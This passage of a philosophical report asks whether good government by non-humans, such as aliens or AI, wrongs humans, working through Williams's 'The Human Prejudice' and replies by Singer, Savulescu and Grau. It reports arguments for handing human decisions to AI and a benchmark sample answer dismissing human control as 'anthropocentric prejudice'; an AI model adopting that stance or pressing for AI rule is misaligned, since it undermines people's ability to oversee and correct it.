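# Does being governed by non-humans wrong people because they are human?

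## The question and the complaint

Political philosophers have long asked what gives some people the right to rule others, and nearly all of them assume that rulers and ruled are both human. Fewer writers have asked whether people could object to non-human rulers, such as aliens or an advanced artificial intelligence (AI), who governed well. The best-known starting point is *The Human Prejudice* (2006), an essay by the English moral philosopher Bernard Williams in which benevolent aliens find that they need to run human society.

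A plainer case isolates the question by comparing two countries of human beings with the same constitution and laws. Officials in both are equally competent and kind. In both, anyone can challenge a decision before a tribunal, get the reasons in clear language and quite often win. Humans staff one government, from the cabinet down to the local planning office, and non-humans staff the other. Do people under the non-human government have a complaint against it that people under the human government lack?

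In this case, the rulers will not turn cruel, and they understand the people in their care and do not ignore them. This rules out the complaints that someone who thinks non-human government wrongs people would probably raise first. Any remaining complaint has to rest on the fact that the governed are human and their governors are not.

### Wrongs, harms and species identity

To govern, or rule, is to make and enforce binding decisions about the shared terms of other people's lives, such as what they may build, what tax they owe, or who gets custody of a child. An adviser whom people are free to ignore does not govern. A non-human agent is a being or system, other than a human being, that acts for reasons or goals. Companies and ministries raise different problems because human beings make their decisions.

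The complaint is that the rulers wrong the governed, and philosophers use "wrong" narrowly here, to mean breaching a duty owed to someone. *Directed Duties and Moral Repair* (Jonker 2020) begins with a promise to help a friend, Stephanie, move house. Someone who breaks the promise does wrong and also wrongs Stephanie, because he owed her the help. Cutting down a redwood just for fun is plausibly wrong too, but it need not breach a duty to anyone in particular. On Jonker's account, the practical difference appears afterwards. Any bystander may blame the promise-breaker, but Stephanie is the one who should receive his apology and any redress, and who has the power to forgive him.

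We can now ask a more concrete question about the two countries: do the non-human officials owe the residents an apology for governing them? Perhaps the most anyone can say is that a world with non-human rulers is sadder or less dignified. If so, the residents, like people who hear about the redwood, can deplore what has happened but have nothing to forgive, because it did not wrong them.

Wrongs also differ from harms. People can harm others without wronging them, as Bowen and Goodrich (2025) note in *In defense of no one*. An everyday example is a baker who draws away a competitor's customers with better bread. People can also be wronged without being harmed. Arthur Ripstein, a philosopher of law, imagines a stranger who lets himself into your house while you are out, naps in your bed in clean pyjamas and leaves without a trace. He has done you no harm, but most people would still say he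 has wronged you. The complaint against good non-human rule has to allege a wrong without harm, because the residents are as well off as they would be under the human government. The stranger crosses a familiar boundary, since you get to decide who enters your home. A defender of the complaint has to identify a comparable boundary that a non-human official crosses merely by holding office.

An act may be worth doing even if it wrongs someone. In *The Significance of a Duty's Direction*, Hedahl (2013) gives the case of Tom, who has made a promise to Mary and so has a *pro tanto* duty to keep it, meaning a duty that counts to some extent but can be outweighed. Tom may have to let Mary down to drive a stranger to hospital. The complaint against non-human rule is also pro tanto, so someone who accepts it could still prefer good non-human rulers to bad human ones.

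Arguments about AI can blur this point. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) proposes that humans hand most high-stakes decisions to AI. Part of the reply to the worry about disenfranchised humans is that billions of beings, most of them digital minds, might benefit for every human who loses a political say. If so, that may settle whether to hand over the decisions, but whether the people who lose their say have a complaint is a separate question.

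Species identity is a person's sense that being human is part of who they are and a source of reasons. Everyone in both countries belongs to *Homo sapiens*, but a resident who cares no more about that than about her blood group lacks a species identity. Species loyalty is a readiness to side with human beings because they are human. Critics call giving weight to species membership as such *speciesism*, on the model of racism and sexism. The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined the term in a 1970 pamphlet against animal experiments, and the philosopher Peter Singer popularized it in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Both were attacking the way a powerful species treats weaker ones. Under the non-human government, humans are the ones who take orders, so it is not obvious that the charge carries over unchanged. Some writers define speciesism as unjustified, which would settle the dispute without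 argument. This report uses the word without assuming that the practice is justified or unjustified.

### The test of distinctiveness

A distinctive wrong is one that remains when every other known fault of the rule has gone. To look for one, we can compare a human government with a non-human one that matches it on everything that makes human rule objectionable: bad decisions, cruelty, contempt, disregard for protest, and domination, which is subjection to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not they use it. Any complaint that people under the non-human government still have concerns what their rulers are. If they have none, the original unease was probably a response to one of the listed faults. Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, reasons in a similar way about rule by the competent, asking which objection remains once an AI does the ruling.

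The effect of the rulers' species is hard to isolate because the two countries also differ in who can hold office and whether the officials are outsiders. In an ordinary country, officials come from among the people they govern, and residents can hope to become officials themselves, which no resident of the country with non-human rulers can do. That difference could produce a complaint by itself. To remove it, suppose that the human government recruits all its officials from abroad and bars residents from office. If the residents of both countries now object equally, they object to rule by outsiders, and the outsiders' species adds nothing to the complaint.

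A difference in competence would also complicate the case. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Authority Under Radical Capability Asymmetry*, argues that theories of government presuppose a rough match in intelligence between rulers and ruled. Rost assesses a hypothetical superintelligent authority on six dimensions, including accountability and non-domination, and finds structural failures on four, two of which better institutions seem able to fix. If that is right, vastly superior minds could not be open to challenge in the way the case assumes both governments are. The case therefore makes the non-human officials exactly as able as the human ones. This makes it a poor model of AI rule, since the usual argument for AI rulers is that they would govern better. But the stipulation is right for this purpose, because people could make the same complaint about being outclassed by their rulers against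 a cabinet of human geniuses.

Telling readers that the rulers are kind and will stay kind does not remove their suspicion, and lingering suspicion can feel just like a further moral objection. A gut reaction to the case is therefore weak evidence until someone can state the objection as an argument.

### The argument in four premises

The species-identity complaint is the claim that rule by non-humans wrongs humans because it offends or overrides their species identity. It can be set out like this:

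1. People identify with their species. Being human is part of who they take themselves to be.
2. This identification is a source of legitimate reasons. A person can be right to act on the thought that someone is a fellow human being.
3. Those reasons bind the rulers as well as the ruled. Non-human officials owe it to the people they govern to respect them.
4. Non-human rule offends those reasons even when it is good rule.

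It follows that non-human rule wrongs the people who live under it, pro tanto, and does so because they are human.

Williams's view that loyalty to one's species is "an ethical concept we already have" supports premises 1 and 2. He does not put the argument in this form, and how far he would accept the other two premises is a matter of interpretation.

Premise 1 is a psychological claim, so surveys of how strongly people identify with humanity can support or undermine it. If many people identify with humanity but some do not, then either only those who do have the complaint, which is odd for a wrong that is supposed to rest on being human, or identification matters less to the argument than premise 1 implies.

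Critics who make the charge of speciesism are attacking premise 2. They can accept that people feel attached to their species, but they claim that this attachment is no better a reason than attachment to one's race. Many of them favour the view that capacities such as self-awareness and rationality matter morally and species membership does not, which its opponents and some of its supporters call personism. If the non-human officials have those capacities, a personist will see no more moral difference between the two governments than if their officials had different blood groups.

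The argument depends on premise 3 more than the premise's wording suggests, and even people who accept everything before it can dispute it. A father has good reason to want his daughter to get a job and to help her prepare for the interview, but an employer who hires a stronger candidate does not wrong him. His reason is legitimate, but it is a reason for him, not for the employer. "Legitimate" can mean that a person does nothing wrong in acting on a reason, or that other people must make room for it. An argument for species loyalty may well establish the first without the second. Humans could then be right to resist non-human rulers who were doing them no wrong. The argument is probably weakest where it moves from having a reason to resist to having a complaint.

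The rival explanations count against premise 4. Some philosophers think non-human rule is wrong because it dominates the governed, others because it gives them inferior standing, and neither fault depends on species. On these accounts, there is nothing offensive about a non-human government that avoids the fault in question. Rule by foreigners is the best precedent for thinking that good rule can wrong the people under it, which supports premises 3 and 4. But it may show only that a group has a claim to collective self-determination, to shape the shared terms of its life in line with its own values, and a nation can have such a claim against other humans.

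Premise 4 has another weakness, which can be shown without a rival theory. A woman might identify deeply with humanity and therefore want whichever government is best for humanity, whoever runs it. Non-human rule does not offend her. A defender of the premise has to explain why identifying with human beings calls for human rulers as well as human flourishing.

### Danger, extinction and AI

Whether non-human rule would be dangerous is a separate question about what rulers might do, and the two governments are equally safe by stipulation. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that a superintelligent AI would be a disaster for humanity even if it stayed sympathetic to human interests. He relies on Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, in which the central evil is domination. Sparrow's objection therefore doesn't depend on the AI being dangerous,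 but it would apply just as well to a human master with the same power.

This question is also separate from whether human extinction would be bad. In both countries people live long lives and bring up children, so the usual grounds for dreading extinction, such as the loss of all future generations, give no reason to prefer one government to the other. Extinction by a natural plague might also be terrible without anyone wronging anyone. Williams's essay involves both topics because he goes on to imagine well-meaning aliens who conclude that humanity should be removed. Someone who objects only at that point does not object to the alien government that came before.

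For most of its history the question belonged to science fiction, but it now comes up about AI because people have begun to seriously propose or oppose AI rule. In June 2026 Bentham's Bulldog argued for handing over control. That November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of the AI company OpenAI, argued the opposite in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for preserving "humanity's control over its own future". They also warned, in a passage that Faisal (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, that even a perfectly aligned AI, one whose aims match what people want, might be beyond human control. The warning is about danger, but the call for control could mean either that losing control is risky or that people have a right to keep it.

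Actual practice is far more modest. Pérez (2026) reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* that Albania gave ministerial rank to a chatbot meant to fight corruption, and that the chatbot has since become entangled in a scandal over public tenders. But the philosophical dispute already appears in the standards researchers use to judge AI models. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models keep to written rules for their behaviour, includes an example in which a user asks whether it would be bad for superintelligent AI to take control of human affairs. The sample answer marked "bad" dismisses attachment to human control as "anthropocentric prejudice". The one marked "good" appeals to autonomy, self-determination and resilience, all of which people could equally invoke against a human ruler.

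## Bernard Williams's argument for loyalty to the human species

The charge of "anthropocentric prejudice" is older than AI models. Defenders of animals had long made it against people who put human beings first, and Williams used the word "prejudice" in the title of a lecture. He gave it at Princeton University in 2002 as the Walter E. Edge Lecture, according to *Bernard Williams*, an online guide to his work. He died the next year without publishing it. In *Bernard Williams*, a reminiscence of his former supervisor, the philosopher Jeff McMahan recalls that a friend sent him the text shortly afterwards. The lecture was published in 2006 in the collection *Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline*.

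Most of the lecture is about how people think of other animals. Williams brings in the aliens only in the last few pages, to settle a point about that subject, and he did not set out to provide a theory of alien government. The earlier pages still matter here because in them he works out what kind of reason species loyalty could be.

### Mattering to whom

Williams begins with the Renaissance, when almost everyone who wrote about human nature assumed that human beings had a definite degree of importance in the universe. Petrarch and his successors thought it was very high. Luther thought humanity was hideously fallen, but he also thought the fall was a central concern of God's, which made it as important as anything could be. Williams finds the same assumption in modern writers who believe they have given it up. When Bertrand Russell dwelt on how tiny the earth is, he was still measuring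 humanity's importance to the universe, and judging it to be very low. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher of the next generation, remarked that the size of the universe impressed him less than it did some of his friends.

In *The Human Prejudice*, Williams denies that there is any cosmic scale of importance. He argues that people who feel human life is absurd because the universe is so large have confused failing a test of cosmic significance with there being no such test. If there is no cosmic point of view, human activities can matter or fail to matter only from our own. He also allows that we might some day meet creatures whose view of us we could respect, but he leaves that possibility until the end.

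Williams first argues that human beings matter to human beings, and that this shows in what we value, such as the idea of human rights, which people have because they are human. He holds that people who favour humans in this way need only believe that humans are more important *to us*, which is unsurprising. They need not believe, as critics suppose, that humans are more important in absolute terms. The philosopher Thomas Nagel (2015) sums up the position in *The View from Here and Now*, a review first published in 2006, by saying that humanism is "just a form of group loyalty". On Nagel's reading, Williams thinks that our partiality to those who share our form of life needs no justification.

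On Williams's view, there is no absolute ranking of beings, so residents under the non-human government cannot complain that lesser beings are ruling over greater ones, and the officials cannot claim office on the ground that they matter more. But Williams defends loyalty to the species entirely from a human point of view. Humans have a reason to act on the fact that humans matter more to them. It is much less clear what reason, if any, this fact gives an alien, to whom other aliens presumably matter more.

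### "It's a human being"

Critics can also object that "He's one of us" is too little to justify favouring human beings. A racist might say the same thing, and when someone says it about race or sex, the right answer is "What's that got to do with it?" Without some further reason, the critics say, favouring human beings is also a prejudice.

Williams answers by looking at how racists and sexists have behaved. Few of them have thought that merely citing someone's race or sex gave a reason for discriminating. At first they just discriminated, and nobody they cared about asked them to explain. Later, when people asked, they had to offer something that at least looked relevant, such as the supposed intellectual weakness of women as a reason to deny them the vote. These claims were false, and people believed them because they helped to sustain the system of discrimination.

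By contrast, people openly give "it's a human being" as a reason, and they do not look for some other fact to support it. If we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send whatever help we can without first asking what these particular people are like. Grau (2016) defends Williams in *A Sensible Speciesism?* and adds an example from the philosopher Cora Diamond, that we do not eat our dead. A corpse has no rationality or self-awareness to respect, so if there is a reason for the custom, it probably has to do with the corpse having been one of us.

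Williams accepts that only humans have highly articulated languages, and literatures and technologies that build on one another over centuries, but he doubts that these facts provide the missing support. Anyone who uses them to justify eating cows would have to say that it is simply better for culture and intelligence to flourish than for whatever cows do to flourish. Similarly, anyone who defends insecticides by saying it is simply better that we thrive at the insects' expense has to explain why, when the diversification of insects is as spectacular as anything in evolution. Calling something "simply better", with nobody for whom it is better, brings back the cosmic scale. We can say that culture is very important to us, but that only restates our preference for human things.

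Williams admits that none of this proves the preference innocent. A critic may say that if we cannot even find a rationalisation for it, the prejudice must go very deep, and that we profess it so freely because we have to justify it to nobody except a few reformers who are human themselves. Williams agrees that this is significant. Oppressed human groups eventually speak for themselves, and other animals never will, which is why the only question about animals is how we should treat them. Grau stresses that Williams is describing how these attitudes have worked in practice and does not claim that they had to work that way, but he thinks a contingent fact about us can still be a deep one.

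This admission matters more for non-human rulers than for animals, because a non-human official can ask why being human should count and can follow the answer. "It's a human being" has stood as a reason without support partly because no creature outside the species has ever been able to question it. Williams's observations about our habits don't show how well the reason would hold up if one did.

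### Why personism has no better footing

The obvious alternative is to judge by capacities instead of species. Singer does this when he explains why killing a human being is usually more serious than killing another animal. He and his co-author Helga Kuhse say that self-awareness, rationality, moral sense and autonomy, or some combination of them, make us persons. Singer also approves of Michael Tooley's definition of persons as beings who can see themselves as continuing selves. According to *The Human Prejudice*, switching to this test changes both the relevant properties and how people apply them, because they now have to check each individual separately. An embryo fails the test because it is not yet a person, and someone with severe dementia may no longer be one.

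Williams asks why properties such as rationality and self-awareness should be morally relevant when being human is not. A personist might answer that we prize them, and that our lives, including our having any values at all, depend on them. Williams thinks this is a good answer, but it cannot show that species is irrelevant, because we also care whether someone is human. The personist could instead say that the world is simply better for containing rationality and self-awareness. Williams replies that she is then picturing our best qualities as "cheered on by the universe", and has returned to the idea of absolute importance. Singer, a utilitarian, gives a different answer from either of these. He holds, roughly, that suffering is what ultimately matters and that persons can suffer in special ways. In response, Williams attacks at length the idea of an impartial observer who takes in all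 the suffering there is.

Grau concludes that the personist "has only the same grounding for her position as we do". This is an argument from parity, and such arguments can undermine both positions as easily as they support one. Someone who thinks a value needs more support than our caring about it will conclude that personism and species loyalty both lack it. Williams thinks no further support is available, so his argument will convince mainly those who agree with him about that. A personist who does agree can no longer dismiss a resident who objects to the officials because they are not human, though she need not share the objection.

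Williams defends a narrower loyalty than the word may suggest. By "human being" he means an animal of our species, and he doesn't think a fertilised egg is one yet. He enjoys the philosopher Jonathan Glover's remark to an opponent of abortion that a man promised a chicken dinner would have a complaint if he got an omelette made of fertilised eggs. He also doesn't think loyalty to humans excuses indifference to animals. Compassion for them is part of what people mean by "humane", and he says that opponents of speciesism quite often have a point about particular policies.

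### The visitors

Up to this point Williams has relied on the fact that no other creature on Earth can argue with us. He then imagines intelligent creatures who can argue with us, have the technology to reach Earth, and live with one another by rules they understand. Williams says that anyone who still thought the only question was how we should treat them would have "seriously underestimated the problem".

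Some cases involving aliens are easy to judge. Robert Nozick once argued that if we may eat animals because they are less clever than we are, sufficiently clever aliens may eat us. Williams replies that it would be crazy to debate the aliens' rights if they proposed to do so, and he quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner on fighting off a tiger. The film *Independence Day* presents an easy case for the same reason, since the invaders want to destroy us and we defend ourselves. The case is also easy if the aliens have come to help, provided that we can recognise what they are doing as help. Film-makers keep such cases easy by making the nasty aliens slimy or metallic and the nice ones furry or cute.

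Williams makes the case harder by separating looks from character. The next aliens he imagines have what may be faces, seething with what seem to be worms. They are quite benevolent and want only to live with us, "rather closely". A philosopher may point out that their kindness, unlike their appearance, matters morally. Williams then supposes that they would like to make the world what we would call more disgusting. These aliens do not govern anyone. Williams uses them to suggest that two species might share every moral principle and still be unable to live together, because much of what makes a place livable depends on human reactions that morality does not dictate.

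Williams then imagines non-human managers who are moderately good-looking by our standards and extremely benevolent and reasonable. They have been much more successful than we have at running peaceable societies, and "they have found that they do need to run them". They have also found that too much self-assertion by a species, or too much cultural autonomy, is destabilising and destructive. So they will painlessly rid us of our prejudices and, as far as necessary, of some of our cultural and other peculiarities. Williams asks what we should make of that.

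Williams describes the case in a couple of sentences, and it involves more than government. The managers change what people think and feel. They also remove parts of human culture, as Grau points out in correcting the philosopher Julian Savulescu, who took them to be removing only the prejudice in favour of our own species. Williams does not say whether they ask anyone's permission, or whether they would leave if people told them to. The non-human officials in the country described earlier make no such changes, and people can challenge their decisions before a tribunal. Someone who recoils from the managers but not from those officials may be reacting to the changes rather than to being governed by non-humans. If the managers made the changes and flew home the same evening, most of what is disturbing in the story would remain, although nobody would be governing anybody.

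The treatment also makes the case a poor test of whether people have a complaint. Suppose that species loyalty is among the things the managers remove. Afterwards, no one minds living under them. Any complaint would have belonged to people as they were before the treatment, and the managers have dealt with it by changing those who might have made it. A human government could do the same with drugs or schooling, and it would be just as sinister.

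### Collaborators, resisters and Basques

Williams asks whether the opponents of speciesism would want us to join the managers on principle. Giving in because we could not beat them, he says, might be sensible if not very heroic. He expects humans to disagree, and calls those who accept the managers' plan collaborators and those who oppose it resisters. He thinks the utilitarians will probably be among the collaborators. The words are not neutral, and "collaborator" would have reminded British readers of his generation of the Second World War.

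The resisters will organise under slogans like "Defend humanity". In *The Human Prejudice*, Williams compares them to a human group, such as the Basques, defending its cultural or ethnic identity against another group that wants to dominate or assimilate it. Basque separatists regard their cause as ethical, and the ethical concept they rely on is loyalty to, or identity with, one's ethnic or cultural group. "Basque" identifies the group in their case, but it is not itself an ethical concept like "cruel" or "just". Similarly, the resisters rely on the ethical concept of loyalty to, or identity with, one's species, and their slogan does not make "human being" an ethical concept.

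Williams says the main lesson of the story is that we already have this concept. We use it when we give special consideration to human beings because they are human, which is why nobody can find a hidden list of criteria behind the practice. We have never had to spell the concept out, because no creature of another species could be moved by the same thought about its own kind. The managers could be, since they presumably have some feeling for their own kind. If they do, they can understand what they are asking humans to give up, but it does not follow that they must respect it.

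McMahan describes loyalty to one's species and identity with it as "thick" concepts, a term associated with Williams. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), these are concepts such as *coward*, *lie*, *brutality* and *gratitude*, which both describe something and guide action. People whose culture includes such a concept can use it to know ethical facts, for instance that a certain act was brutal. They can lose that knowledge if the concept and its social setting disappear. On this view, a resister who says that collaborating would be disloyal may be stating something she knows. But thick concepts guide the people who live with them, and an alien who has studied human loyalty the way an anthropologist studies a taboo need not be guided by it.

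Williams notices one large difference from the Basque case, which is that aliens and humans cannot have children together. When one human people absorbs another, intermarriage tends to blur the line between them, and after enough generations there may be nobody left who belongs only to the absorbed people. The line between humans and aliens would remain. If the comparison reveals a complaint that only another species could provoke, it is probably about this permanence. The rest of the comparison suggests that the complaint does not depend on species, because the Basques make their claim against other human beings. It shows that this kind of loyalty is familiar and intelligible, but also suggests that people are defending a group's identity, which the group can lose to rulers of its own species.

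Williams shows that the concept of loyalty to the human species makes sense, but he does not claim that every use of it is good. He observes, without pursuing why, that critically minded people tend to distrust group loyalty in dominant groups and favour it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. Under the managers, humans would be the subordinate group for the first time, so they might be entitled to a sympathy that they do not get when they are dominant, as they are over battery hens. He also says that such loyalties can give a life energy and a particular character. He contrasts them with a utilitarian ideal he finds bleak, the travelling welfare worker who goes round "turning on and off the taps of benevolence". But he notes that coercive rhetoric, lies about differences and violence have often accompanied movements built on group identity, and he says that some of these faults carry over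 to how people express loyalty to their species now.

*No Easy Answers*, a review in The New Republic, raises a similar worry about Williams's other work, that his stress on people's deepest attachments might lead him to defend "tribal partialities" with a clear conscience. The review then notes that he did not do this. He was an egalitarian and a social democrat, with little faith in the wisdom of everyday thought. His treatment of the resisters fits that description, since he grants them an intelligible ethical cause but still requires them to show that it is a good one in the circumstances.

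### "Which side are you on?"

Collaborators have to persuade other humans, so they need arguments that humans can follow. Williams considers whether these arguments would have to be peculiar to humans. That would put the collaborators in an absurd position, like a Basque in favour of assimilation who could use only arguments peculiar to Basque culture. Williams concludes that the collaborators can rely on principles they share with the aliens.

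Some philosophers think that the correct moral principles are ones any rational agent could share. Even if that is right, the collaborators may not win the argument, because the shared principles might not determine how two such different species should live together. The best arrangement could then be a non-aggression pact and a respectful distance, and human peculiarities would survive. Williams adds in a footnote that Kant applied the moral law to rational agents as such, yet put one version of his central principle in terms of how we must treat humanity.

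Suppose, though, that the two species are going to live together. Shared principles are unlikely to justify our prejudices and may not even require the aliens to tolerate them. By hypothesis, the aliens know from long experience that tolerating prejudices like ours leads to instability and injustice. They will want to end our prejudices, and Williams writes that "on these assumptions we should agree". The collaborators would then be right. This is a striking concession from someone whose best-known sentence on the subject defends human identity, and it is easy to miss because he takes it back almost at once by asking what else would follow.

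The aliens might then seek to remove us. Fair-minded and farsighted aliens could study our history and decide that our prejudices are beyond reform, so that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. Williams says only that the collaborators might agree, not that they would have to, or that informed and benevolent aliens would in fact reach this conclusion. If the collaborators held back, he does not see how they could be sure that their reluctance was not, by their own standards, another self-serving prejudice. They have already given up cultural autonomy because it failed a test set by principles that do not depend on being human, and they can hardly exempt the wish to go on existing from the same test.

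The argument works better against some collaborators than others. One who thinks we should do whatever leaves the universe with the least suffering or injustice has no obvious point at which to stop cooperating. Another might hold that it is wrong to kill persons of any species who have done nothing to deserve it. She could let the aliens run the schools and the courts but refuse to let them kill anyone, and her reason would not depend on the victims being human. Her position is more awkward if the aliens remove humanity without killing anyone, for instance by painlessly preventing any more births. She would then have to find a right that this violates, or admit that she cares about the continuation of humanity, which is the sort of attachment the resisters appeal to.

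At this point, Williams says, there seems to be only one question left: "Which side are you on?" He offers no further argument, and it would be odd if he did. Asking for an impartial reason to side with humanity would restart the process, since a reason that counted equally for the aliens led to the difficulty in the first place. In his final paragraph, he says he thinks the mistake is hoping to justify everything about humanity's hold on the world "before a higher court". People who hope for this will either deceive themselves that they have succeeded or see that they never will, and come to hate humanity. Williams himself finds plenty to loathe in human beings, but he does not loathe their sense of their ethical identity as a species.

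Whether this refutes anyone depends on how the reader takes the last step. Singer later accepted the consequence that Williams meant as a warning. Grau, who sides with Williams, ends by asking what philosophers should do when one person's *reductio* (an argument that a view is absurd because of what follows from it) is another's "courageous biting of the bullet". He attributes the disagreement to a difference in sensibility between those who let moral theory revise what people ordinarily think and those who do not. He doubts that further argument will ever fully resolve it.

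### What Williams does not say about the managers

Williams never says that the managers wrong the people they govern. In *The Human Prejudice* he defends the coherence of a concept and calls the resisters' slogan "an ethical appeal in an ethical dispute", and that dispute is among human beings. "Which side are you on?" is a question for a human who is thinking of helping the aliens, and it would make no sense to ask the aliens. If his story contains an accusation, it is against the "collaborator", who betrays other people. So although the essay supports the first two premises of the species-identity complaint, it gives no argument for the third, that people's reasons for species loyalty also bind their rulers.

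His other writings come closer to one. In his political essays, as Nagel explains, Williams held that a state is legitimate only if its power over its subjects is more than sheer coercion. It must meet what he called the Basic Legitimation Demand by offering its subjects a justification that can persuade them by standards accessible to them. A justification from the point of view of the universe, or one that satisfies only the rulers, is not enough. This demand would apply directly to the managers. If most human beings could not accept the only case for the managers' rule by their own standards, then even kind managers are merely coercing people.

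Williams does not apply the demand to his aliens, but whether a ruler meets it does not depend on the ruler's species. A human conqueror who could justify himself only to other conquerors would fail it, while non-human officials who clearly explained their reasons to people who found them persuasive would pass. All non-human rule would fail only if human beings cared so much about who governs them that no justification from a non-human could persuade them. That is a claim about human psychology, and Williams thought the standards by which people accept or reject their rulers change over time.

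Like much of his philosophy, Williams's demand for loyalty comes from his suspicion of anyone who claims to judge human life from outside it. He rejected systematic moral theories, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, much of his work aimed to keep moral theorising from alienating people from their deepest values and projects. He objected that utilitarianism treats a person as a channel for producing good results and requires her to drop her own commitments whenever doing so would produce better ones. The alien managers would require the same of the whole human species. He also held that a person's reasons must start from her own motivations, so he did not think that the aliens' better judgement would automatically give humans a reason to comply.

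Williams's wider view of ethics is harder to reconcile with the essay. Nagel reports that for Williams ethics always belongs to a local perspective, "not a universal human perspective". Yet the resisters speak for all of humanity, including people whose ways of life could hardly differ more from their own. If ethics is that local, it isn't clear why we should be loyal to the species rather than to a smaller or larger group.

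Williams seems to have been aware of the question. In his own description of the lecture, on a University of Oregon page for a recording of it, *The Human Prejudice (5 of 8)*, he says that critics of the human prejudice are projecting human attitudes onto the universe. In a longer version of the description, on the blog Man Without Qualities (*Bernard Williams*, 2013), he ends by recommending that we "argue out from what we care about" and ask who else could count as one of "us". That sentence does not restrict "us" to human beings. Humans who had worked beside non-human officials for two hundred years might come to include them. On that reading, Williams's loyalty could give people a reason to resist the aliens when they arrive, but not to resent the aliens' descendants.

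## Is loyalty to one's species a prejudice?

Singer answered Williams's last question in 2009, in a book of replies to his critics. His answer, quoted by Grau, was "I'm on the side that does what is right." Singer thinks it takes courage to say this, because people instinctively tend to stand by their own tribe, country, race or species, right or wrong. He finds it far-fetched that a fair-minded and well-informed judge could see no alternative to removing humanity. But if removing humanity really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he thinks we should overcome the instinct and side with the judge.

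*The Speciesism Debate* (Hopster, 2019) sets out the underlying principle that like interests deserve equal weight. Two starving animals may need different food, so equal weight doesn't always mean equal treatment, but neither animal's hunger counts for less because of its species. Likewise, if residents of the country with non-human officials are miserable about who governs them, their misery counts exactly as much as the same misery would in any other creature, and their loyalty to their species adds no weight. On Singer's view, there is nothing to weigh when a resident is perfectly content but thinks that humans ought to govern humans.

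Singer's slogan "right or wrong" is an unflattering description of loyalty. A woman who gives her brother the spare room ahead of a stranger treats being his sister as one reason among others, without claiming that he can do no wrong. The slogan contains no argument against giving loyalty that much weight. It is fairer to the case Williams chose, where loyalty would have to outweigh a vast improvement in the universe. Loyalty has much less to outweigh in the comparison between the two countries, because both governments serve people's interests equally well. Asking which side does what is right therefore doesn't settle the choice, and a resident could let loyalty decide without leaving the governed any worse off.

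### Half the neighbours are made of silicon

Savulescu argues that loyalty to the species shouldn't count even then. He holds that being human is only a matter of being able to interbreed or having a certain chromosomal structure, and that such facts have no moral significance in themselves. He thinks consciousness and rationality do matter morally, so someone who favours humans is being arbitrary in a way that a personist is not. Grau counts this charge at least six times in Savulescu's essay.

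Savulescu asks us to suppose we discover that half of the human population is based on silicon rather than carbon. The silicon people are our colleagues and in-laws, and until now neither they nor we knew they were different. Savulescu expects that we wouldn't be very bothered and would go on treating them as before, even though biologically they can't belong to our species. He concludes that if we don't mind, species was never what we cared about.

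Grau agrees that we wouldn't mind but denies that the conclusion follows. He argues that Savulescu has mistaken "human being" for a biological term, when the concept that matters in ethics is the everyday idea of the kind we belong to. People had this idea long before they knew anything about genes, and it is partly evaluative. Grau quotes the philosopher Raimond Gaita, who says that our conception of humankind grows out of our responses to one another and "takes little notice of the scientific criterion". By that conception the silicon people are human. The case shows that a laboratory test for being human has no moral importance, which Williams had no reason to deny.

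The philosopher Sophie-Grace Chappell, discussing an earlier version of the case by Peter Carruthers, prefers to say that we would have discovered a second species of moral persons. Grau thinks the choice between the two descriptions matters little, but it matters a good deal for the question of non-human rule. About half of the cabinet would presumably turn out to be silicon. If Chappell's description is right, non-humans have been governing us for years, and we would not much mind learning of it. If Grau's is right, the case contains no non-human rulers, so we can learn nothing about them from it.

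Grau's description also has a drawback. Since their chemistry can't make the silicon people human, their shared life with us presumably does. They grew up among us, laugh at the same jokes and have buried their parents in the same cemeteries. The everyday concept excludes a newly arrived alien official because he hasn't shared that life, but his great-grandchildren might. An objection to him on that ground is closer to an objection to strangers than to an objection based on species.

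A rich concept can still be morally bad. White people in a segregated town decided who was white by using an everyday category that was older than genetics and full of value judgments, and it was a vicious one. Grau shows that Savulescu attacked the wrong concept. Whether the right one deserves anybody's loyalty is a separate question, which we can't settle by pointing out how much the concept means to us.

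*In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (Patrone 2013) defends Williams against Savulescu and traces the dispute over human genetic enhancement to a disagreement about which questions to ask. Some philosophers want to settle whether enhancement is permissible by asking about rights, duties, benefits and harms. Others think we first have to ask what it means to be human, which can look like mere prejudice to the first group. Patrone concludes that "there is nothing obviously wrong with being a speciesist". If that is right, it helps people who resist non-human rule more than it helps the complaint that such rule wrongs them. That complaint is about rights and duties, and a consideration can matter a great deal to what it means to be human without bearing on either.

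### The unconscious and the dead

Another of Savulescu's arguments doesn't depend on how anyone defines a species. He takes Williams's burning building and supposes that the human beings inside are permanently unconscious. Most people feel much less sure that we should then use everything we have to rescue them. He adds that doctors disconnect the feeding tubes of patients in a persistent vegetative state, and takes this as evidence that we don't value those lives. He thinks we valued the people in the original fire because they were persons.

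Grau doubts that withdrawing a tube shows this, and he says Savulescu has been selective about which practices he consults. Grau cites our treatment of the dead, and also the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who observes that we think a child has a right to learn language but a chimpanzee doesn't, even one clever enough to learn some. McMahan, who shares Savulescu's general outlook, admits that our eating and funeral customs are hard to justify by looking only at the characteristics of individuals. He asks whether this difficulty counts against the customs or against the theory that only those characteristics matter.

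Both sides seem partly right. The case of the unconscious patients suggests that being human isn't enough for full moral concern, and the case of the child suggests that it counts for something. But neither case resembles government by non-humans, where the residents and their officials are all conscious, rational persons, so personhood gives no reason to favour either group. We still don't know whether being human carries extra moral weight when everyone involved is a person, and we can't learn that from a case in which one party has lost all consciousness.

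### Resisting for one's own sake

Savulescu thinks that humans may resist if an alien or an enhanced being tries to kill them for the sake of a better world, just as a deaf person may resist someone who wants to kill him for the same reason. He defends this by appeal to self-interest, which he considers a source of reasons independent of morality. In his view, a man whose moral duty is to die for his country might still have most reason to desert.

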